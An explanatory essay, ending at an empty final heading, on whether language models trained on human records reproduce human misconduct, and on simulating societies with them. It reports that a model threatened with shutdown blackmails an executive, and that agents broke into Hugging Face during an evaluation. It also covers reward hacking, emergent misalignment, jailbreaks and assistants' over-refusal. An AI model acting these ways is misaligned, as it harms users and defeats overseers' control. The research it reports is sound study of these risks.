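# Would AI that learns from all recorded human behaviour reproduce the worst of it, and what would that mean for simulating human society?

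## What is the plan to learn from human records and simulate society?

Social simulation means building an artificial population, letting its members act, and observing what the population as a whole does. A famous early example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Each simulated resident was a red or blue dot that moved away if too few of its neighbours shared its colour. That single rule was enough to produce divided neighbourhoods. But the model couldn't represent residents' views on taxes or how they would respond to a rude neighbour. To study such things, a modeller had to write more rules by hand, and those rules covered far fewer situations than people face.

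Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer an alternative to the hand-written rules. They learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for their own purposes, and given a description of a person and a situation, they can produce what such a person might say or do. The plan has two steps. The first is to train a model on recorded human behaviour, meaning the text, choices, transactions, images and other traces that people leave behind. The second is to fill a simulated society with copies of that model, each playing a different person, and test laws, messages and institutions on them before anyone tries them on the public.

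Joon Sung Park, who founded the company Simile after several years of simulation research at Stanford, states the ambition most openly. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that science fiction about advanced societies always features "simulations that really help guide the society", and he thinks a first attempt at one is now possible. He would use it to study questions such as when bank runs happen, how nations might overcome their collective action problem over the climate, and which signals precede the collapse of a democracy. He imagines single runs that cost $100 million and take months, on an instrument he likens to a "CERN of human society", after the particle physics laboratory. He wants to use the results to make society better.

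Academic researchers have started on smaller versions of this plan. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults would judge Canada's national AI strategy. It also lists earlier simulations of macroeconomic activity, vaccine-hesitancy campaigns, diplomatic positions, and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. *S²-MAS* (2026) provides 500 million personas for society-scale simulations.

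The difficulty is that the records show people as they are, including their insults, fraud and prejudice. The usual way of learning from the records has no step that separates these from everything else.

### How prediction picks up behaviour

A developer gives a neural network part of a passage that somebody wrote, and the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word the writer actually used slightly more probable, and repeats this over text on the scale of the internet. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the finished network as a statistical model that computes a conditional probability for every potential next word, given the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Conditional probabilities matter for simulation because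 they reflect the difference between what tends to follow a recipe and what tends to follow a threat.

The score for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Suppose that 3% of the recorded replies to some comment are abusive, and sort all replies into two kinds, abusive and civil. If the network gives abuse a probability q, its average penalty is

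−0.03 ln q − 0.97 ln(1 − q)

If the network gives abuse a probability q of 10%, its average penalty is 0.171. If q is 0.1%, the penalty is 0.208. The penalty is smallest, at 0.135, when q is 3%. With any number of possible replies, the average penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. This is because the penalty is the sum of the data's entropy, which no predictor can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match the frequencies and positive otherwise.

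So the best predictor matches the conditional distribution of its data, and about 3% of the replies drawn from it at random are abusive. The penalty does not reward kindness, and a network that left out the abuse would score worse. Real networks only approximate this ideal because their size and data are limited. The 3% is also an average. Given the whole thread as context, a network may assign abuse a probability far below 1% after a question about growing tomatoes, and far above 3% in the middle of a quarrel about football.

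Imitation means training a system to produce what the people in its data would produce in the same situation. A base model is a language model trained only for prediction. In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant using examples of good answers, ratings or rewards. This makes the replies they want more probable, so the 3% may change. A persona is a character, real or invented, whose behaviour a model can produce in a suitable context.

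Park has worked with both base models and assistants. In 2022, he and colleagues simulated an online forum with GPT-3. He told Sequoia Capital that the model did not follow instructions and needed odd prompting tricks, but had plainly encoded a lot of human behaviour. Complex agents that could reason about their memories became possible only with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that also changed how the simulated people behave.

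Whoever runs the model has one more dial. Temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the software draws a word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then renormalises, which means dividing by the total so that the results again add up to one:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, abuse stays at 3%. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, so 0.97 becomes 0.941 and 0.03 becomes 0.0009, and after renormalising, abuse drops to about 0.1%. At 2, it takes square roots, and abuse rises to 15%. A real model applies the setting word by word, so the effect on whole replies is more complicated than in this example with two outcomes. Low temperatures suit people who want dependable answers, but in a simulated crowd they make any minority behaviour rarer.

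### Twenty-five people in a small town

Simulating a person's day takes more than a language model that can produce one plausible remark. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes software built around a version of ChatGPT to do this. The researchers tested it with 25 simulated residents in Smallville, a game world of houses, shops, a café, a bar and a college. Each agent started as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, works at the pharmacy counter, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. The researchers explain in a footnote that it is shorthand to say agents do things. The model writes text, and the game software turns the text into movement.

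Everything an agent perceives goes into a memory stream, a list of time-stamped sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty." The list soon outgrows what fits into a prompt, so the software gives every memory three scores and adds them with equal weight:

- Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, which leaves 89% after a day and 43% after a week.
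- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model itself supplies when the software asks how poignant the event is. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, one representing the memory's text and the other the present situation.

The software rescales each score to a 0-to-1 range, then adds as many of the top-ranked memories to the prompt as will fit.

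Agents also need to draw general conclusions from their memories, a step called reflection. When the researchers asked Klaus, an agent playing a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, the version with only observations picked the dormitory neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The software gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompts it for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for general conclusions that cite the supporting memories, and stores those conclusions in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With one reflection on record that Klaus cares about research and another that Maria does too, Klaus chose Maria.

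Planning addresses a different failure, in which a model that picks the most likely action at each moment has Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. To prevent this, the software first has the model outline the day in five to eight broad chunks, then split these into hours, then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan as another kind of memory. At every time step, it uses the model to determine from the agent's latest observations whether the agent should continue its plan or react. If the agent reacts by speaking to somebody, the model writes each line of the conversation from the memories of the agent speaking.

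The researchers ran the town for two game days. An agent named Sam was standing for mayor, and Isabella, the café owner, planned to hold a Valentine's Day party. At the start, no other agent knew of either plan. By the end, eight agents knew of the candidacy and thirteen knew of the party, and the researchers traced each case to an actual conversation in the agents' memories. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Three of the others said they had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to go.

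A hundred people ranked the agents' interview answers by believability. They placed the full system above versions without reflection or planning, and above answers that paid crowdworkers had written in character. But believability is a standard for fiction, and Smallville wasn't modelled on a real town, so there was no real behaviour to compare it with. The researchers also gave Isabella the intention to throw the party, although in Park's podcast account she has the idea herself. They gave Maria her crush on Klaus too. The agents invited guests, decorated and turned up on their own.

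The agents were too nice, a defect that bears directly on bad behaviour. Mei greeted her husband formally and thanked him for the talk. Other agents proposed a Shakespeare reading and a networking event for Isabella's party, and she rarely said no, though neither idea suited her character. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning was the cause.

### What "85% as accurate" is measured against

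Testing whether a simulated person matches a real one requires data from real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans who varied in age, region, race, education and politics. Each spent two hours talking to an automated interviewer that followed a script by sociologists, beginning with their life story. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and completed a personality inventory. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

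The simulated person is simpler than a resident of Smallville. For every question, the software puts the whole interview transcript in the model's prompt and tells the model to imitate the interviewee. On the General Social Survey, these agents gave the same answers as the people they imitated 68.85% of the time. When the people themselves retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the well-known 0.85.

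That is a fair way to score the agents, since nobody can predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them. But a score of 85%, or 0.85, means the agents got about 69% of the answers right, and random guessing would score about 0.33 on the same scale. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour life-story interviews added 14 points. Most of the accuracy came from what the model had already learned about people of a given description. The interviews still helped, and the agents scored 0.79 even with 80% of each transcript removed.

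In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The interview agents now matched 69.4% of answers. The comparison is rough because the revision also dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, but better models seem to have helped very little. Adding the participants' other survey answers to the prompt raised the match by about three points. This fits Park's remark to Sequoia Capital that progress in simulating people has "sort of plateaued" while the same models keep improving at problems with right answers. The remark helps Park promote his company, which trains a different sort of model, but his own data support it.

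### Centaur

The 1,052 agents use a general model, with information about each person in the prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), at Helmholtz Munich and elsewhere, changed the model instead. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they collected trial-by-trial data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote every experiment as plain text. The collection, called Psych-101, includes experiments on gambling machines with unknown odds, memory, category learning, planning and more.

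Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, after further training on this material. The researchers used ordinary next-word prediction but counted prediction errors only on the words that record a participant's choice, so that the training would fit the behaviour and not the instructions around it. They froze Llama's own parameters and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

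The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training. Its average penalty on their choices was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had devised for particular tasks. This means Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also still predicted choices well when the cover story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a two-option task gained a third option, and on logic problems, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data.

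Two further results matter for simulation. When Centaur played a well-known decision task by making its own choices, it reproduced the spread of human strategies, including the two distinct camps into which people fall, rather than the play of an average person. It had also learned something particular to people, since in a game where people had to predict an opponent, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%.

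Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues against treating good predictions as a sign that the model shares the mechanisms of human thought. Someone who only wants forecasts can disregard this objection as long as the new situation resembles the old ones. But a policy worth simulating is often one that nobody has tried, and in that case matching human outputs gives less assurance that the forecast is right than matching the mechanisms behind them would.

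### From one person to a society

This accuracy was measured one respondent at a time. The 1,052 simulated people never interacted with each other, and the residents of Smallville, who did interact, weren't based on real people. Simulating a bank run requires agents that both match real people and interact, and errors may build up as agents treat each other's mistakes as evidence.

Park's answer is to divide simulations into those that converge and those that diverge. He argues that some outcomes come out the same despite small errors. For example, almost any simulated network of people grows a few hubs with far more links than the rest. Other outcomes, such as an election or the outbreak of the First World War, depend on details. For these he would run the simulation perhaps a hundred times and report how often each outcome occurs. He concedes that working out mathematically which questions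 converge and which diverge is still a research problem. Of the targets he names, the collapse of a democracy looks very much like one that diverges. Repeated runs would show how uncertain the simulator is about it, but not whether the simulator is right. If the simulated people never say no, for instance, that flaw will be in every run, and the runs can agree with each other and still be wrong.

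### What the records leave out

Recorded behaviour is a lopsided sample of behaviour. Park stresses what he calls the say-do gap: language models learn largely from what people have said online, and people do not always do what they say. The gap appears in the 1,052-person study's economic games, where generosity cost participants money. In the revised study, predictions of participants' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever description the model received. Guessing the group average each time gives an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The two-hour life-story interviews, which helped a good deal in predicting opinions, therefore did not help predict choices involving money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people understand themselves and which values they express,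 but may miss how these turn into action when incentives are involved.

The obvious fix is to record what people do. Centaur's data consist of people's choices, though they made them in front of an experimenter. Park says Simile is training on a large store of randomised trials, including pricing studies, and is talking with clients about using their customer data. The revised study also mentions the possibility of passively recording people's computer use, with their consent.

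The Smallville researchers warned that agents may be least believable for marginalised groups, because the underlying models have little data on them. Recruiting real participants only partly fixes this. In the 1,052-person study, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and every interview was in English.

The gaps in the records probably distort the picture of bad conduct in both directions. Online text may well overstate some of it, because public insults are recorded while quiet evenings are not. It surely understates conduct that people hide, such as embezzlement. A machine could therefore reproduce its records perfectly and still be wrong about how much cruelty and deceit a society contains, and of which kinds.

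### The companies

Simile launched publicly on 12 February 2026 with $100 million from a round led by Index Ventures. Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026) lists Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer vision researcher, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the backers. Karpathy's reason was that developers shape language models into one consistent character, although the training data come from vast numbers of people. "Why simulate one 'person' when you could try to simulate a population?" he wrote. Park founded the company with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, his former advisers and co-authors on both agent studies. The participants' data from the 1,052-person study stay at Stanford, for academic use only.

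Less than six months later, Simile raised another $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in a round led by Greenoaks, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Its clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy chain CVS Health, which used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Gallup, the polling firm, builds digital panels on the platform and helps Simile reach real respondents. A client names a population, Simile collects interviews, surveys and behavioural data from people in that population, and the client can then ask their simulated counterparts as many questions as it likes.

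The company claims much more than this. Simile's launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, claims "the first AI simulation of society" and says a model in development will predict human behaviour in any situation. Park has said that Simile anticipates about 80% of the questions analysts ask on earnings calls. Dina reports claims of 85 to 99% accuracy, but notes that the figures are the company's own and that critics contest the premise. Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people alive, but in February, according to Observer, its models were based on data from hundreds of thousands of people.

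Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile compares the simulated and real spread of answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares for each possible answer, and treats anything below 0.15 as strong evidence for a decision. That is a loose standard. If 45% of real people and 59% of simulated people favour a proposal, the majority has flipped, but the distance is only 0.14. For the comment whose replies are 3% abusive, a simulator that produced no abuse at all would also pass, with a distance of 0.03. For comparison, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys for a system that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews.

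Many other startups are doing work similar to Simile's. *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) lists several, including Aaru and Prior Computers. Aaru simulates customers using public and proprietary data, such as service calls, and reached a valuation near $1 billion in December 2025. Prior Computers is a venture by brain and psychology researchers from MIT and Harvard. Mint's *Vectorial raises $3 million in funding to expand its AI model* covers a smaller startup that claims 87% accuracy on published benchmarks, and rightly cautions that such benchmarks do not establish how well simulated answers predict what real customers will do. So far, these companies' paid work is mostly market research, and simulating bank runs and failing democracies is still only a hope.

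### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about these systems tend to run three questions together.

Fidelity means that simulated behaviour matches that of the people simulated, including how much it varies and how often rare and ugly acts occur. This can be measured, and in the revised 1,052-person study, simulated answers were more uniform than real ones, even with rich interviews.

Whether a machine behaves well depends on what it does to the people who use it or are affected by it, and even a perfect match with human behaviour does not settle that. A base model that produces abuse 3% of the time because people do is faithful to them, but it would make a bad customer-service assistant. Isabella, the simulated café owner who agreed to everyone's ideas for her party, behaved very well but was a poor likeness of a real café owner.

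The worry that an AI is limited by its data covers two claims. The first, an ability ceiling, is that a system trained on human data cannot become more capable than the people in it. Game-playing programs that learn from rewards have already passed that ceiling in their own narrow domains. The second, a moral ceiling, is that such a system cannot behave better than those people do. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and neither follows from how faithful a simulation is.

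## Do systems trained on human records reproduce the worst of them?

A model trained only to predict human records preserves whatever abuse they contain, which partly supports the common argument that a machine trained on those records must turn out as bad as the people who left them. But most people now use assistants that developers have trained further, and bad behaviour in those assistants has several origins. Some of it is copied from the data. Some is a human failing that is stronger in the machine than in people. Some has little to do with imitation, because a system that learns from rewards can learn to cheat without an example to copy.

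Researchers also measure different things as bad behaviour. They may deliberately try to elicit it, count how often it appears when ordinary users ask ordinary questions, or put the model in a situation where misconduct would be useful. The same model can score near zero on ordinary questions and very high when researchers try to elicit bad behaviour, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

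### Four early cases of copying

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. The company had built it from public data and from lines written by its staff, some of them improvisational comedians, and Tay also picked up material from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was praising Hitler and insulting women, and Microsoft withdrew it after less than a day. Tay is weak evidence that a machine which learns from the public learns the worst of the public, though people still cite it as proof. Users had organised to corrupt it, and they got some of the ugliest posts by telling it to repeat their words. Nobody measured what it would have written without their interference. Developers have since become wary of letting public chatbots learn from strangers during conversations, and an assistant's parameters now normally stay fixed while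 people talk to it.

A proper measurement came in 2017, when Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program called GloVe had computed these lists from 840 billion tokens of web text, using only how often words occur near each other, so words that keep similar company get similar lists. For any word w, the researchers calculated

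s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words

and then compared two groups of words, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over both groups

With groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. Comparing flowers with insects gave 1.50. Comparing names common among white Americans with names common among Black Americans gave 1.41, and psychologists had already found the same pattern in people by timing their reactions. In a variant of the method, how strongly the word for an occupation leaned towards female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in that occupation. The embeddings had picked up racial stereotypes and labour statistics in the same way, and the numbers alone can't be used to tell them apart. Today's language models compute a new list of numbers for each word in its context, so this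 exact test no longer covers them.

Lies and errors can also come from the record. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to test for this, with 817 questions on which many people hold a false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. That gap is somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as we would expect if they were imitating human text, because a model that predicts text better also predicts popular myths better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model of GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, but that it improved a great deal after post-training. Post-training adds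 few facts, so the base model presumably had many of the right answers already and produced the myths because people write them.

GPT-4chan is the purest case of copying. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open base model, on 134.5 million posts from Politically Incorrect, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots on the same board, where they posted thousands of messages in the board's style. Kilcher did not systematically measure how offensive the model was, but he reported that it scored higher than GPT-J on *TruthfulQA*, a test of truthfulness. The training made the model nastier without lowering its score on that test, so different kinds of bad behaviour don't always increase together. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads, but anyone with an open model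 and a similar collection of posts could repeat the exercise today.

### Biases in post-trained assistants

Post-training has not removed every copied bias. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan) tested nine popular models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving protected attributes, such as race and gender, and found significant biases. Models have also picked up less obvious prejudices. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars. Models have no stake in who drives, so they most likely learned this bias from their training text.

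Measurements like these can be sensitive to how a question is formatted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up. A large and repeated difference in how a model treats two groups of people may survive this criticism, but a small one found in a single format probably reflects the format.

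### How bad code brings out a villain

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming and answers that contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

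Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects, with correct and incorrect answers to each, and fine-tuned copies of the model on either the correct or the incorrect answers. They then gave the copies 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on correct answers passed. When asked how to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the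 effect does not depend on breaking down a model's habit of refusing.

Open models behave similarly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They then sampled 30 replies to each of eight questions from each resulting model. Between 17% and 35% of each model's 240 replies were misaligned. Control models fine-tuned on good answers in the same subjects each produced at most one misaligned reply in 240.

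These rates come from questions that leave ample room for harmful answers, such as one of OpenAI's 44 prompts, which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted this unevenness. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the standard questions unrealistic and the results sensitive to the grader's cutoffs. A rate of 35% therefore doesn't tell us how often such a model would harm a typical user, but the comparison with the control models is much harder to dismiss.

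### The text behind the "toxic persona"

Why would insecure code lead to talk of enslaving people? Wang and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model. While GPT-4o processes a token, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list from the middle layer as a sum of a few standard patterns:

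activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that moment. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features but could use only 64 at a time, which pushes each feature towards representing something recognisable. The researchers trained it on the base model with pre-training text, because they expected the important patterns to form during pre-training, and then applied it to the assistant.

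Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much their strength rose after fine-tuning on bad answers, took the top thousand, and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model writes. Ten features stood out. Adding the strongest one made the ordinary GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. They called this feature the toxic persona. Its rise in strength separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

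To find out what the feature represents, they searched public text for the passages that activate it most. The strongest matches were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. In one, two wartime airmen laughed about firing into mansions on a mountainside. Another, from a news story about Australia's Ernie awards for sexist remarks, quoted a slogan that made light of rape. In chat logs, the feature responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the assistant to play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. One activates on long passages of mock advice, including a satirical guide for executives who want to create a hostile workplace.

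The people who wrote these passages often disapproved of what they described. The Ernies exist to shame the people who win them, and satirists write bad advice to mock those who follow it. A model can still learn how a sexist speaker talks from a newspaper that quotes a sexist remark to condemn it. But much of what the model learns about cruelty comes from people reporting, ridiculing or inventing it, which is not a fair sample of how cruel people behave.

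Vetter and colleagues reached a similar result with other models. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features that cause misalignment. The top documents were fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and many political opinion posts. The four models' training data is secret, so the million documents stand in for it. A strong activation also does not prove that the model learned the feature from documents of that kind.

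### An assistant as one character among many

These findings fit a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user of the finished product is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that its staff would not know how to train an assistant without it.

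A toy calculation shows why narrow training could have broad effects. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to a reckless character and 99.9% to a careful one. The reckless character writes insecure code half the time, and the careful one 5% of the time. Each insecure program in the training data then multiplies the odds on the reckless character by ten, so three programs move the odds from 1:999 to about even. The model also becomes more likely to do whatever else the reckless character does. Fine-tuning isn't literally this calculation, and OpenAI used 6,000 examples, not three. But Wang and colleagues propose the same mechanism, in which training strengthens a bad character the model already knows because that makes the bad answers more probable.

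So far, training on people's own bad writing has not had the same effect, though one might expect it to if this is right, since the bad characters came from such writing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from real software and on wrong answers that people had given to maths problems. As long as the model stayed coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona was barely active. In the toy calculation, an honest mistake is only weak evidence of a reckless author, because careful programmers write bugs too.

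That explanation doesn't fit what Vetter and colleagues found, because their human-written text was full of villains. They took web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, cleaned them up, attached a suitable question to each and fine-tuned three models on the result. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and the model that reached it gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they instead used questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration, misalignment reached about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Question-and-answer pairs inspired by random documents had a weaker effect, which suggests that the content matters as well as the form.

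Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing bad character to the role of assistant rather than create a new one. Villainous advice written in an assistant's voice would teach the model that the assistant is a villain, whereas a fan page about a villain would teach it only that villains exist, which it had already learned. They have not distinguished this explanation from the possibility that model-written text has some special property, and Wang and colleagues allow that more plainly malicious human writing might still have the same effect. But on present evidence, a moderate amount of nasty human text added late in training is less dangerous to an assistant than text in which an assistant misbehaves.

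### Emotions and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. The paper explains that this is unsurprising because training pushes a model to act like a character with human characteristics, so it may well develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. The representations affect behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. They are somewhat like the toxic persona in that researchers can strengthen or weaken one and observe the result.

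In one test, the model plays an AI email assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. According to The Decoder, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening its representation of despair raised the rate, and strengthening its representation of calm lowered it. The model was an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious move. Still, the result suggests that, besides insults and stereotypes, the model learned a pattern from human writing in which desperate people do things they otherwise wouldn't.

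### A bias larger than the human one

In all these cases the model resembles somebody in the record. Showing that a model exaggerates human behaviour is harder, because it requires measuring people on the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, did this for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing.

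*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans from a representative sample. The researchers gave them all 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than the people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example, in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Answering "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it is a contradiction. The pattern held in a second study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas,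 and in a third with real quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

So the models exaggerated a human weakness. But in the problems about the common good they were more altruistic than the participants, and more willing to donate money or help a competitor. Those results don't fit the idea that models reproduce the worst of human behaviour.

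A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on the choices of participants in psychology experiments. Training Llama to be a good chatbot had apparently produced the exaggeration, since learning to predict people had not. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. People may reward an assistant for being more cautious than they are themselves.

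Later work supports the omission bias but shows that its size varies a lot between models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote each dilemma in two versions that swap what happens if nobody acts. In one version, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell him to, and the question is whether you do. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether you stop him. Somebody who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no to both means choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer. Across eight models, the share of these double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Larger models had a lower share in every family they compared. For example, it was 49% for the small Llama 3.1 and 11% for the large one.

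The bias averaged about 30% on the 218 scenarios, which Lee and colleagues had selected for moral disagreement, and 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but gave a double "yes" in 23% of cases, so it had largely replaced one inconsistency with the opposite one.

Language models' lean towards "no" in moral judgments looks much less like a moral failing once the effects of wording and answer order are measured. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing and whether "yes" or "no" came first. This splits the apparent bias exactly into a preference for a word and a preference for a position. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which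 −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, almost no preference for rejecting proposals remained.

Some newer models have the reverse problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, scored −0.08 on the ordinary test and so looked almost unbiased, but it had a hidden preference of 0.42 for giving the affirmative verdict. When the models could state their decisions in free text, their positions agreed well with those from Huang's separate rating scales.

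This lean can't be an exaggerated human one either, because it runs in the opposite direction. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the same habit and found that they leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

### Misconduct that comes from rewards

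A system that learns from rewards can learn to behave badly without a bad example to copy, because training makes whatever raises the score more likely, and that can include cheating. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

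However, imitation and reward can work together. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with an automatic grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. This training provided only scores, with no villainous text to imitate. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A score carries far too little information to describe such a character, so the persona must have been in the model already, and the grader made it useful for earning high scores.

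### "Trained on us, so as bad as us"

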